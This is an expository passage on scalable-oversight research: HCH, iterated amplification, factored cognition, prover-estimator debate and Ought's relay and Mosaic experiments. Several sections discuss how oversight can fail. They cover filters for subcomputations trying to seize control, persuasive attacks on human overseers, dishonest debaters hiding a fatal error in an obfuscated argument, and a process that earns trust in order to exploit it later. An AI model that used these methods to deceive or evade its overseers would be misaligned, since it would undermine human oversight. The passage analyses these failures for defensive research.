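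Taking a majority vote of three checks works well if computations go wrong independently of one another. Suppose one computation in a million goes wrong, and a check takes 100 times as much work, so it is 100 times as likely to go wrong. Each check then fails one time in 10,000, but at least two out of three fail only about three times in 100 million. Voting is easier here than in Christiano's earlier scheme for choosing between plans, because the checkers only have to answer yes or no.

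The independence assumption fails if some input misleads every checker. For that case, the proposal relies on ascription universality. A question-answering system is universal in this sense if it knows everything that could reasonably be ascribed to any simpler computation. Suppose an AI model writes a story by copying an obscure book. A human supervisor can't search every book and may miss the copying, but a universal supervisor would know whatever the model knows, including the story's source. Similarly, if a computation inside HCH is trying to take control, it in some sense "knows" why its plan would work. A universal filter would know this too and could reject the result.

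The word "reasonably" excludes trivial tricks. A program that answers yes to every question will say yes when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but that doesn't mean it knows the theorem. Christiano compares two systems by asking which one we would trust. The first system's beliefs dominate the second's if our best guess always matches the first system's answer, whatever we learn about the two systems.

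This makes the definition depend on our judgment. Shah noticed that a system could satisfy it by giving us convincing but invalid arguments, because we would then trust that system over everything else. The definition therefore can't protect against persuasive falsehoods unless something else keeps them away from the person who decides what to trust.

Evan Hubinger found another gap. A training process might search for ways to betray its users and store the results in a model as a simple table. A universal supervisor that looked only at the finished model could miss the danger, because nobody would say that a table has beliefs. The supervisor would have to cover the entire training process.

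Shah said he didn't fully understand the filter and wanted a concrete example of a malicious computation running on top of well-meaning people. According to a later description, the filter has no formal definition yet.

### Security amplification

Filtering and voting are weak defenses against an argument that would persuade any copy of H, because the copies doing the filtering or voting would be persuaded too. Christiano defines an attack as any sequence of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating. Security amplification is the problem of combining many cooperative agents into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them.

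Christiano proposes that H should never see enough of an attack at once for it to work. Suppose we can measure how complex a question is. Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person, and let k⁰ be the level at which questions become too simple to split. If kᴬ is greater than k⁰, the group can break any dangerous question into pieces that are each safe. An attack on the group then has to be more complex than an attack on one person. By building groups out of groups, he hopes to raise the complexity of the simplest attack until nobody could find one.

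To measure complexity, he imagines asking H to pick a question at random. If H picks question Q with probability µ(Q), the complexity of Q is k(Q) = −log µ(Q). In base 2, a question that H would pick one time in a million has a complexity of about 20 bits. Half the time, H makes the pick by taking a random question, imagining answering it, and choosing one of the N subquestions that come up.

Now take a subquestion Q′ that could have come from several parent questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on. The method gives

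µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N.

If no parent contributes more than 1/(2N) of the sum in brackets, Q′ is at least as probable as any of its parents, and so no more complex. "When did this happen?" is a good subquestion in this sense, because it could come up in deciding whether an event caused the Great Depression or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. With 16 subquestions per question, 2N is 32, or 2⁵, so each subquestion has to leave out about five bits of information about its parent.

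This gives one precise meaning to Richard Kennaway's suggestion that Hugh should only ask about "smaller" questions. It also shows the problem with asking "How should I approach this question?" when H includes the whole original question. Anyone who sees the subquestion can identify its parent, so the argument doesn't show that the subquestion is any simpler than its parent. Christiano was sure that his definition of complexity wasn't the right one and expected people to find a better one.

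Christiano considered testing directly how simple an attack on a person could be. Someone who works full time and tries one random question every 30 seconds gets through about 200,000 a year, so ten people would get through two million. He guessed that they would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often if they looked for suspicious questions instead of picking purely at random, so testing the equivalent of 100 million random questions seemed feasible. He felt "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ questions to contain no attack on a careful, well-informed person, and "pretty unsafe" with 10³⁰. He didn't know where between those numbers attacks would start to appear.

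These numbers are guesses about people, but even the lower one is small compared with the trees discussed here. Even without an attack, a tree of 1.1 billion copies handles about eleven times as many questions as Christiano felt safe with.

He had also considered a kind of fixed point in 2016. H can guard against a misleading argument by reviewing an outline of how H evaluated it and judging whether that evaluation should have convinced anyone. But an attacker might construct an argument that convinces H, where the outline of H's evaluation also convinces H, as does an outline of how H evaluated that outline, and so on forever. Security amplification could then never make an attack harder than finding that argument.

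Christiano had trouble thinking of a plausible example of an unreasonable argument that H would endorse being convinced by at every level of review. He also wasn't sure he should call such an argument unreasonable, given H's endorsement, but its conclusion could still be false.

### The price of short messages

The most direct defense is to limit what H can read. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) distinguishes high-bandwidth from low-bandwidth oversight. In high-bandwidth oversight, H can read as much of a question and its replies as time allows. In low-bandwidth oversight, H reads only inputs from a limited set and passes everything else to other copies of H without reading it.

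The limit allows only short messages. By Saunders's estimates, a set of 10⁸ inputs allows about ten words of ordinary English, or any two-word combination from a 10,000-word vocabulary. A set of 10³⁰ allows about 38 words of ordinary English, or any seven-word combination from that vocabulary. If Christiano's guesses are right, a ten-word message would probably be safe and a 38-word message probably wouldn't.

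If the permitted set of messages contains no attack, a larger tree can't discover one, because H only reads messages from that set. In a high-bandwidth tree, adding copies of H makes it more likely that one will be misled and pass the misleading argument to the others. Saunders concludes that high-bandwidth oversight doesn't stay secure as it grows. A safe set only guarantees that each copy keeps cooperating. Cooperative copies can still end up optimizing for the wrong thing by asking what the user's values are and then which action is best.

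H loses abilities under these limits. Christiano uses Dai's case of a person who has learned to translate French from many examples and can't explain how. That person can translate a sentence by reading it, but not by directing helpers who each see only a piece. The translations get worse as the limits tighten. After enough rounds, H may know no French and be able only to suggest using a dictionary.

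Christiano was willing to accept such losses provided that enough copies of this "impoverished overseer" could still solve arbitrarily hard problems by working together. They could then make up for lost skills by learning to use outside sources, such as human translators. He left open whether this condition holds.

Saunders reports a small test of how far simple observations might go. Christiano played a game three times in which two debaters argued about the contents of an image that the judge couldn't see. One debater might say that it shows a cat because the ears are pointed, then defend the claim about the ears by saying that two lines meet at 60 degrees. If the debaters still disagreed at the end, the judge could look at a single pixel. Christiano believed that the honest debater could win quite easily, and that amplification could therefore classify images without anyone seeing a whole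 one. Three rounds are very little evidence, and the process is nothing like ordinary vision.

If H has only a limited number of possible inputs, developers could record H's response to each one and replace H with the resulting table. Saunders later described a version in which a safety team writes the table, with 100 million questions and a rule for handling each. He trusted this more than a tree of well-meaning people hired to answer whatever arrives, because he expected such a tree to eventually hand control to an unsafe process, by accident or on purpose.

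A commenter objected that this gives up much of what made HCH attractive. Researchers had hoped to avoid having to find and solve every problem of reasoning in advance by having an AI system learn to reason as people do. A team that writes the table has to find and solve all those problems first. Saunders largely agreed but thought a table could include some protection against mistakes, such as 1,000 extra questions that check whether an answer makes sense.

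Dai extended the translation example to H's knowledge of how to help users and keep them in control, which the whole scheme depends on. As with translation, people may be able to do this when they see the whole situation but be unable to break it into pieces. If so, restricting H to short messages would remove the ability that the restriction is meant to protect.

Short messages also make it harder to divide up the work. Saunders points out that if people can't split a hard problem when they can read whatever they like, they won't be able to when they can read only ten words at a time.

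## Whether all hard thinking can be divided into small questions

A tree of copies could avoid every mistake and every persuasive falsehood and still be useless if nobody can think through hard problems in small pieces. Christiano was fairly optimistic that people can, and guessed that a tree with ten levels could start without calculus and work out general relativity.

The optimists' intuition comes from problems like choosing where to buy a house. There may be 300 cities, each with 30 neighborhoods, and each neighborhood may have 30 features that matter, such as safety, price and distance to the shops. Someone with years to spare could look into all 270,000 combinations alone. A tree can give each one to a different copy and combine the reports. This works as long as many copies who aren't experts can together do what an expert could, even if they don't reproduce one person's long train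 of thought.

House hunting divides easily because the parts hardly affect one another. A copy can look up a neighborhood's crime rate without knowing anything about its parks. Most of the dispute is about problems whose parts do affect one another, or where someone has to learn a great deal before contributing anything.

### What an ideal H could compute

Computer scientists judge how hard a problem is by how fast the work grows as the question gets longer. Hubinger first applied this measure to HCH in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). He assumed H could reliably solve all problems in the class P but nothing harder. For problems in P, the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. He then asked what H could solve by consulting copies of H.

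For weak HCH, he at first proved only that H could reach PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. In that proof, each message contained the computer's entire memory, which limited the memory to what could fit in one message. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* removes this limit by dividing the work better.

The new proof shows how H can work out what any Turing machine that finishes within exponential time would do. The machine moves along a tape, reading one symbol at a time. A fixed table of rules determines what it writes, which way it moves and which internal state it enters next. H knows the table and asks a copy what state the machine is in at a step late enough that it must have finished. A copy with a question about step i asks three questions about step i − 1: what state the machine was in and what symbol it was reading, what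 symbol was just to the left, and what symbol was just to the right. The copy can then apply the table. Questions about other parts of the tape also go back one step at a time, until they reach step 0, where H can read the answer off the original question.

No copy sees the whole tape, and all the messages are short. Even in a run of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which is far too long for anyone to follow, H can write the number of any step in at most 31 digits. However, the number of copies in the tree more than doubles with each step of the machine, so simulating even 100 steps takes more than 10³⁰ copies. A trained model would have to learn each answer only once, but for the run of 2¹⁰⁰ steps it would still have to learn more than 10³⁰ answers.

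Strong HCH can do more because H can use pointers. H stores a Turing machine's tape as a chain of pointers, carries out one step of the machine and passes the chain on. The tape can then be arbitrarily long, so strong HCH reaches R, the class of problems that a computer program can decide. These results are lower bounds, so either version of HCH might be able to do more.

Hubinger makes the strong assumptions that H never makes a mistake on a problem in P, however long it is, and follows the strategy in the proof exactly. He also assumes that training works perfectly, so the model gives the same answers H would give while consulting it. One commenter objected that P poorly describes what people can do. The commenter could solve a small logic puzzle of a kind that is probably outside P in general, but couldn't multiply a trillion numbers together, which is in P. Another commenter argued that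 no physical machine can solve problems outside P efficiently, so nobody will ever build the perfect model. If so, safety arguments that assume a perfect model wouldn't apply to the models people do build. Hubinger has described the proofs as something like analogies, which give a rough idea of how powerful each proposal is.

The proofs also assume that somebody else has supplied the table of rules that H applies. They show that copies of H can divide up any known procedure, but not that copies without a procedure could discover one, which is the part of thinking that people find hard.

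### When no copy understands the whole

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this gap central to his criticism of Christiano in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). He imagined copies who start out knowing arithmetic, can learn algebra by the end of the day, and then stop. He asked how a system of such copies could ever invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that takes account of how the slope of the error changes without writing out the full table of second derivatives. People can picture a second derivative as acceleration, but Yudkowsky knew of no comparable picture that would let someone without calculus use this method in a design, and he thought such a person would be very unlikely to come up with one.

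The copies could still succeed by carrying out the steps of a program that is itself intelligent, but then their good intentions would not affect the result. Yudkowsky compared this to a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The man can't use the rulebook to order the food he likes, because he doesn't know what the symbols mean. Similarly, a copy that understands neither a method nor the reasoning that uses it can't make sure that the method serves good ends.

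Christiano replied that he thinks systems go wrong because some process in them is optimizing for the wrong thing. His plan is to start with agents that contain no such process, combine them in a way that doesn't introduce one, and repeat. He said this doesn't assume that a system made of well-meaning parts must itself be well-meaning. He agreed that the plan fails if the copies can only become more capable by running a program they don't understand. He called this a disagreement about whether people can divide up thinking, and wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

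A reader of the exchange thought that ordinary companies fall in between. They make things that no employee could make alone, but their executives roughly understand the whole and rely on managers to notice serious problems in a department. On this view, a tree in which the people at the upper levels understand the plan in outline is quite different from a crowd of clerks.

Yudkowsky also questioned how far amplification could go. Christiano had offered the Go program AlphaGo as a model because it improved by training its network to predict the results of a search that used the same network. But the rules of Go determine who has won, so each round of training had an outside check. Yudkowsky imagined another network that plays somewhat better if it runs for longer, and whose developer repeatedly trains new networks to imitate the longer runs. If running for longer stops helping, further training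 stops helping too, and nothing outside the network can show whether its moves are still improving.

Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time. He expected that people, even working in short sessions, would eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions that matter. Yudkowsky thought this might be true of a civilization of long-lived Paul Christianos, but he wasn't sure that people of below-average intelligence who each lived for one day would ever invent the wheel.

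In 2018 Christiano thought there was a good chance that people could learn to break up tasks such as designing Hessian-free optimization, and that good demonstrations would appear within one or two years. Two years later, he said there had been reasonable progress on easier problems in physics, but it was much slower than he had hoped.

### A week or ten minutes

The amount a copy can learn in one session may matter more than the number of copies. Sessions have to be fairly short because training requires many examples of H at work. Yudkowsky recalled Christiano saying that nobody could collect enough examples if each took a month.

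One commenter on Yudkowsky's criticism gave the example of working out how to upload a human brain to a computer, which they thought would take the equivalent of at least a year of general reasoning by a competent scientist. Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, really couldn't match one scientist working for a year. Together they would do about 1,900 years of work. They could consider different approaches and, for each one, check different constraints, build different models and compare them with different observations.

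The participant agreed that this would probably work with weeks, but not with minutes. A scientist with a week might spend a day or two learning what the others had found and still have time to add something, but a scientist with ten minutes couldn't finish catching up. Ten million ten-minute scientists would do about 190 years of work in total, but the participant doubted that they could match one scientist with a week unless they acted as "human transistors" in a machine that none of them understood.

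Christiano's answer was that the knowledge itself can be divided. Suppose a theory says that reality is the only thing that satisfies two conditions. One copy can know the first condition and another the second, and together they can work with the theory without any copy knowing all of it. He claimed that anything people can write down formally, including calculus, can be divided this way. On this view, intuition is a fast way to reach conclusions that would take longer to reach with the formal rules. The tree can be slow, because distillation trains a fast model to give the same answers.

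Some methods for solving problems record all their progress in one compact table, so anyone can continue the work. Another commenter thought that creative work in science isn't like this, because a scientist working on a hard problem also remembers which approaches failed, why they failed and which ideas seemed promising. If it takes a week to absorb all this, a scientist who has only a week will have no time left to contribute anything, and neither will the next scientist with the same limit.

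Christiano asked for examples of scientific understanding that people can't divide. He accepted that a tree may have to replace a flash of insight with a search through a huge number of possible solutions, and that this search may find one that merely fools whoever judges it. He hoped to use many more copies for judging solutions than for finding them, which only helps if copies can divide up the judging. He also accepted that the tree might lose practised skills, such as translating French, and have to relearn them from data. Christiano thought the important question was whether H could still reach any level of sophistication with the help of copies if H had never practised the task.

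### Evidence from companies

Wentworth's argument about persuasive messages was part of a broader criticism of the factored cognition hypothesis. He thought that anyone who had done skilled work outside a university, at a company with more than about a dozen people, would know that people are bad at dividing up problems. In his view, everyday experience of the economy provides far more evidence than any experiment could.

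Wentworth was responding partly to sandwiching, a type of experiment that the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed. A person who lacks expertise works with an AI model that has it, and researchers compare the result with what a human expert would have done. Wentworth said that business owners who don't know the law have been running this experiment for centuries with lawyers who don't know what the business needs. He expected that an owner who was also an expert in contracts would write a much better contract than an owner and a lawyer working together. He had seen the same thing with product designers who could write code, and with a mortgage adviser and a customer.

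These cases are better evidence about people working with AI models than about HCH. All the copies in HCH start with the same memories, so each of them knows what the business needs. They lack legal training, but a copy who spends a day reading about contracts becomes a slightly better version of Wentworth's expert owner. Whether that is enough again depends on how much one copy can learn in a session.

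Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, described a problem that applies more directly to HCH. He agreed that ten people can design a better and more complex device than any of them could alone, but in his experience they have to explain things to each other constantly, until they all understand much of the same material. He would expect the project to collapse if 100 people tried it with a tenth of the time each.

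Byrnes blamed leaky abstractions, simplified descriptions that leave out something that later turns out to matter. In his last job he often worked on the algorithms, read laser and chip specifications, and went over what customers needed, all for one project. He wasn't the best person for any of these tasks. But the best solution to a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm, and a chip problem sometimes disappeared when someone realized that the customers needed something slightly different. One person had to know about both parts to notice such solutions.

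The transit example from Christiano and colleagues could run into the same trouble. Suppose the copy answering the construction question finds that moving one station by two blocks would halve the cost of a tunnel. The copy judging how useful the line would be has assumed the station stays where it is. In weak HCH, neither copy knows what the other is doing. The construction copy would have to mention the idea in its answer, and the copies above it would have to see that it matters and ask new questions about usefulness.

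In reply to a similar objection, Christiano said that a copy can consult anyone. If the construction copy wants to know where the station could go, it can ask, and a new branch of the tree will work out how useful each location would be. This repeats a lot of work, but in iterated amplification only one copy works in each round, and the model stands in for the rest. A greater difficulty than the repeated work is that the construction copy has to realize that the station's location might be worth asking about. Byrnes's examples suggest that people often realize this only because they already know about the other part.

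Shah thought Wentworth had missed several important differences between HCH and companies. The workers in HCH are identical and want the same thing, so there is much less politics. It is also practical for developers to work out a very elaborate method of cooperation, because they only need to teach it to one model, while a company would have to teach it to every employee. And the tree grows exponentially. After 100 rounds of amplification with two consultations per copy, the model approximates an organization of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) workers, which could use strategies that no human organization has ever tried.

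Wentworth accepted the point about methods, but said that if so much depends on such methods, people should be testing them on human teams now. He was unconvinced by the point about size, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. Shah conceded that size helps only if a larger group does at least slightly better than a smaller one at every stage.

Shah and Wentworth disagreed less about small groups. Shah thought a team of copies of himself would do far better than he would alone if they had time to get used to a method and improve it. Wentworth thought a small team of his own copies would do much better than he could alone, and that a large group would be fine mainly because it wouldn't use very many of them. We can't infer much from either prediction about copies who have only a few minutes each. Shah had correctly predicted that people would do poorly in an experiment where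 they passed a programming puzzle along a chain.

### How much has to divide

Some hard work can clearly be divided. Wentworth gave production lines and competitive markets as examples, and was much more optimistic about dividing mathematics than anything involving the real world. One reader pointed out that startups worth over $100 million almost always have more than 100 employees. Wentworth replied that companies often hire people because they are already valuable, and that Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars.

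Another reader guessed from a handful of projects, mostly in programming, that a team's output grows with the square root of its size. By that rule, a tree of 1.1 billion copies would do as much as about 33,000 people working alone, though nobody has tested the rule at anything like this scale. But how much a group produces is different from how hard a problem it can solve. A group of 100 can always match its best member by letting that person do the whole job, whereas the factored cognition hypothesis requires the group to succeed when no member does a large part of the work.

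Wentworth accepted that some tasks divide well. He asked whether alignment contains any subproblem that people can't divide without missing something crucial, and he thought one would be enough to ruin the approach. If solving alignment involved 200 subproblems, and each had an independent 99% chance of being divisible, the chance that all of them were divisible would be only about 13%.

This calculation is too pessimistic in some ways. There may be several routes to a solution, and people could work on a hard subproblem for months in the ordinary way and give the tree the result. A copy can also report that it has failed, which is much less dangerous than giving a wrong answer. The main danger is a subproblem that seems to divide well but doesn't, because no copy's question includes a consideration that the answer depends on. If developers use the tree only to check the work of a capable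 AI system, as in Leike's plan, they need to divide the checking but not the work of producing what is checked.

### Better informed than any simpler computation

Christiano made this narrower requirement more precise in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), which defines ascription universality, the property his filter for dangerous computations relies on. HCH would lack this property if some ways of reasoning worked very well but no team of people, however large, could understand them.

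Let C be any computation, such as a chess program or the training of a neural network. C might not answer questions, so Christiano considers every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it. For example, we could assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer what it must believe about the position. If a program outputs 1 for a number but would have output 0 if the number weren't prime, we could say it knows the number is prime. The only condition is that the method of ascribing beliefs doesn't do the difficult computation itself.

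Next, he needs a way to say that one set of beliefs is better informed than another. He can't require it to be more accurate on every question, because even someone who learns a true fact will become less accurate about a few things. He uses the judgment of an observer instead. Let E be the observer's expectations, and let E₁ and E₂ be those of two systems. E₁ dominates E₂ if, for every bounded quantity X and every simple fact Φ about what the two systems believe,

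E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁(X) | Φ(E₁, E₂)].

Suppose one system gives a bridge a 30% chance of collapsing and a second gives it 70%. If the first dominates the second, an observer who learns both numbers will say 30%, because the observer expects the first estimate to already reflect all the information behind the second.

A question-answering system A epistemically dominates a computation C if A's answers dominate every set of beliefs that one could reasonably ascribe to C. No fixed system can dominate all computations, since some will always be too complex for it. A therefore gets more resources when C is more complex, and it is ascription universal if it can dominate every C with the resources allowed for that C. Christiano hopes that the extra resources needed are small. He wants HCH with kN consultations, for some constant k, to dominate anything that HCH could compute with N consultations.

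If the observer knows something that H doesn't, HCH can't dominate the observer's beliefs, so it isn't universal from the observer's point of view. This is a difficulty for proposals that protect H by allowing only short messages, since an H who has forgotten French fails the test when the observer speaks it. Christiano suggests judging such a system from the point of view of someone with equally limited knowledge, but admits that it is then hard to tell whether that point of view is good enough.

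He also considers which computations would be hard to dominate. A program may predict well because a search over many programs selected it for past success. If the program derives its predictions from axioms, HCH can follow the steps, see that the axioms explain the past data, and come to trust the axioms. But if the program simulates a room atom by atom, HCH has to work out which atoms make up Alice and Bob before it can learn what the simulation implies about them.

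In the hardest case, the program fills in a large table of numbers by a mathematical rule and reads its stock market forecast from one corner. The other numbers may also correspond to facts about the world, but they have no labels. HCH would have to find an interpretation that explains both the rule and its success, and there may be no short argument for why the rule works. Christiano thought a careful reasoner could do this, but called his discussion speculative. He worried most about methods that "just work".

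### Ramanujan's intuition

The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan is famous for methods that worked without a clear explanation. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019), Alex Zhu retells a story about a puzzle. The houses on a street are numbered 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as the numbers to its right. The puzzle is to find n and x.

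Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction, an expression in which each denominator contains another fraction. It gave the solutions for streets of every length. When asked how he had done it, he said he knew the answer was a continued fraction as soon as he heard the problem. He then asked himself which one, and the answer came to him.

Copies could solve this particular puzzle without any insight. The condition on the houses reduces to x² = n(n + 1)/2, so H could give each of the 451 possible values of n to a different copy and ask whether n(n + 1)/2 is a perfect square. Only the copy with n = 288 would say yes, and the house is number 204. Ramanujan's method would also be easy to check. One of the fractions it produces is 577/408, where 577 is 2 × 288 + 1 and 408 is 2 × 204. But dividing the work this way would not lead anyone to think of a continued fraction. For many of the nearly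 3,900 results Ramanujan compiled, there is no short list of cases to try.

Zhu applied this to an AI system that proves theorems in Ramanujan's style. If HCH is ascription universal, it should be able to dominate such a system. Zhu accepted that explicit, step-by-step reasoning is enough to check Ramanujan's results, since other mathematicians have proved nearly all of them, but he saw no reason to think it could reproduce the intuitions that led to them. As far as he knew, no mathematician since Ramanujan had reasoned in the same way.

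Christiano answered that a universal system can trust an intuition because it has worked before, without having to reproduce it. "Has this process usually been right?" is an ordinary subquestion that a copy can answer from past results. HCH only has to do more if the same intuition also suggests things that nobody can check. Even then, a good record is some evidence, as long as "this process is right" was initially more plausible than "this process is right only when people can check".

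A reply pointed out that this evidence might be weak, because both hypotheses predict the same results in every case people have checked. No number of successes can then favor one over the other. If they started out almost equally plausible, the bad one will still have a probability of nearly 50% after a million correct theorems. Christiano agreed that the serious case is a process that tells the truth to earn people's trust and intends to exploit it later. HCH would then have to know what is going on inside the process.

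Dai doubted that HCH could find this out with little computation. He guessed that it would have to reverse-engineer the theorem prover to learn how and why it works, and then reason in the same way. That could require untangling a very convoluted program and developing new theory, such as a better account of uncertainty about mathematics. Dai saw no reason why this should take only k times as much computation as running the program. If N is a billion and k is ten, HCH needs ten billion consultations, but if the number grows with the square of N, it needs 10¹⁸. Dai thought the number could grow faster than any power of N.

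He also noticed that if H and the helpers in iterated amplification understand everything the model does, they are in effect writing a program by hand, by making small adjustments to the model. He thought this was a slow way to program and unlikely to keep up with developers who train models without understanding them.

One commenter suggested a less compute-intensive version of Christiano's filter, which rejects any computation that HCH can't understand within kN steps. This protects people from what they don't understand but also denies them its benefits. For example, they could keep the theorems that the AI Ramanujan can prove, but would have to discard its other hunches.

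### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Checking a long argument looks easier to divide than writing one, because each copy only has to judge one step. An unlimited tree could check every step, but a real system needs some way to choose which steps to check. In AI debate, an opposing AI system points to the weakest step, and a human judge only has to check that one.

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020) reports a serious problem found in tests of debate with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument that contains a fatal error but gives no clue to where it is. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to point to a false step.

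Suppose, for example, that a dishonest debater claims a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that the number isn't prime without finding its factors, but finding them takes vastly longer by any publicly known method. The dishonest debater splits the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these 1,000 statements is false, but not which one. If it guesses wrong, the judge sees a true statement and the dishonest debater appears to be right.

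Rejecting every argument of this kind wouldn't help, because an honest argument can look exactly the same. If the number really were prime, all 1,000 statements would be true, and the honest debater would have no single step that proves the point either. (A quick test settles the matter for primes, but most questions have no such test.)

Checking steps at random works only for some arguments. If an argument has a million steps and one is false, checking 1,000 of them finds the error 0.1% of the time. If the conclusion can be false only when at least 1% of the steps are false, checking 500 steps would expose a false conclusion more than 99% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate might let people trust arguments too long to read, but perhaps only ones that are small compared with the computation used in training. They thought iterated amplification might have the same limitation.

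Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose a way around this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI system, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to give each smaller claim a probability, not find the false one. The prover then picks one of these claims and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They debate that claim in the same way, and repeat the process until they reach a claim small enough for a person to judge.

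In the example with the large number, suppose the 1,000 ranges seem equally likely to contain the smaller factor. The estimator can then give each statement that a range doesn't contain the factor a 99.9% chance of being true. A prover that also doesn't know where the factor is can't find a mistake in these estimates. If it says that one of them is too low, it will usually be right, but it wins very little each time and loses a great deal when it is wrong. The dishonest prover therefore can't benefit from hiding an error from its opponent if it can't find the error itself.

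Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in this protocol an honest debater can win using about as much computation as its opponent. Older protocols could require the honest debater to do something practically impossible, such as factoring the number. The proof applies to debaters that play the game well, so training still has to produce them. People also have to judge the smallest claims correctly.

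The main assumption is stability, which roughly means that a conclusion shouldn't depend on very small changes in the probabilities of the claims that support it. A conclusion that rests on the average of a thousand measurements is stable, but one that needs a thousand separate steps to all be true isn't, because lowering each step's probability from 100% to 99.9% lowers the conclusion's to about 37%. If the only argument for a true answer is unstable, an honest prover may fail to convince the judge, though a dishonest one still gains nothing by lying. In mathematics, people can get around this by having a computer check every step of a proof, but they have no such check for a long chain of reasoning about whether an AI system's plan is safe.

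## Ought's experiments with people

Christiano wanted experiments on simple tasks to settle whether people can divide up thinking. Ought began running them in 2018, first with programming puzzles and reading tests, and later with arguments about film reviews.

### Ten minutes each

Goldhaber and Evans's *Solving math problems by relay* describes an experiment in which 103 programmers volunteered to solve puzzles from Project Euler between September and November 2018. Project Euler is a website whose problems need both some mathematics and a working program. One puzzle is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player worked on a puzzle for ten minutes, leaving notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. A new player then took over for ten minutes, and so on until someone got the right answer, which the website could check.

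The players started 40 puzzles and solved four in 48 hours of work. Goldhaber and Evans estimate that one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. One long chain took nearly seven of the 48 hours, so the other puzzles got only about an hour each on average. Some of those would probably have gone unsolved even without any loss from handing over the work. Still, people working alone for an hour on each puzzle would probably have solved more than four.

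The 41 players in the long chain made a lot of progress, but one wrong line of code was still there at the end, because ten minutes wasn't enough to understand both the puzzle and the program. On another puzzle, 13 attempts produced an answer that was wrong by only a hundred-millionth. The relay worked better on a third puzzle, which players solved in three attempts by quickly building on each other's work.

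One player later recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole ten minutes reading. This player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job. One puzzle needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which the player could write without understanding the rest of the puzzle. Finding a bug was harder to turn into a self-contained job.

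Wentworth heard about the relay from a participant and described it as a complete failure. He thought each player had about five minutes, but wasn't sure. In his account, the notes were mostly useless and people kept repeating work until one person, usually the same one, ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle in a single turn. Wentworth thought this basically matched the official account. Goldhaber and Evans also describe messy notes, but they give the limit as ten minutes and include a solution that several players built together.

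Shah made his prediction before anyone played, and he also assumed ten minutes per player. For one hard puzzle, he expected the relay to take more than 50 times as long as he would alone, which meant over 250 hours of work and over 1,500 players. He thought a 45-minute puzzle was much more feasible. He suggested that the fifth player might ignore the earlier notes, work out a method, and leave later players to write the program. Wentworth heard that something close to this had happened. The results fit Shah's general pessimism but can't test his estimate, because players spent less than 50 hours on all 40 puzzles combined.

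The relay also differed from HCH in important ways. Players worked in a chain rather than a tree, didn't have to divide a puzzle into parts, and varied a lot in skill. Ought (2018) reported that some couldn't have solved these puzzles alone, and that players usually needed several turns to learn to make a small contribution and leave the work in good order for the next person. Goldhaber, who led the project, didn't think it showed much about factored cognition. The trouble could have come from the choice of puzzles, the mix of players or the software.

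### Reading tests in 90-second pieces

Ought's other experiments in 2018 were closer to HCH. They used Mosaic, a web app Ought had released as a prototype earlier that year. Each participant saw one question and could send subquestions to other people. In seven one-hour sessions, groups of seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations mostly worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Participants usually had 90 seconds per turn.

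A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one or two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few. Ought thought the time limit had made people frantic and the problem needlessly hard. It became more optimistic about limiting how much each person could read and write, perhaps to 400 characters. It also introduced "oracles", participants with the full text and unlimited time. They answered the subquestions that people could obviously divide up, so the other participants could work on those where this was in doubt.

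The report's author was reluctant to draw conclusions but thought factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". With more time and practice, the participants could probably have learned to answer SAT questions reliably. However, the author suspected these questions didn't involve the hard part of the problem.

Ought also tested how much work a computer could take over by remembering what people had done. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, answered questions about how to evaluate two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language. The software could then evaluate every other expression in that language without him. Elkins already knew the procedure, as in Hubinger's proofs. Dividing up a known procedure may take very little human work, but the reading groups had to find a procedure first.

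### From answering questions to judging answers

In March 2019, Ought stopped asking people to produce answers in pieces and asked them to judge other people's answers instead. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Judging an answer is often easier than producing one. Checking a Sudoku solution, for example, takes much less work than finding it. If experts or AI systems can already produce good answers, a tree doesn't need to reproduce their abilities. A judgment of which answer is better can also be used directly as a training signal.

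The first version was a game about album reviews from the music magazine Pitchfork. A judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of an album but could read no more than 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One gave an honest answer, and the other tried to trick the judge with a plausible wrong one. The judge could ask up to six questions. Both experts answered each question, and a new judge, working under the same rules, had to decide which answer was honest. A branch of questions ended when a judge chose an answer without asking anything further. The experts could lie about what the review meant, but not about its wording or where a quotation came from.

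Ought couldn't show that this worked reliably. One tree ran for over two months and reached 42 subquestions, with 22 people completing 195 assignments, but produced no final answer. To keep trees small, Ought let the two experts agree on a single branch to explore, and each accepted the other's answers on the other branches.

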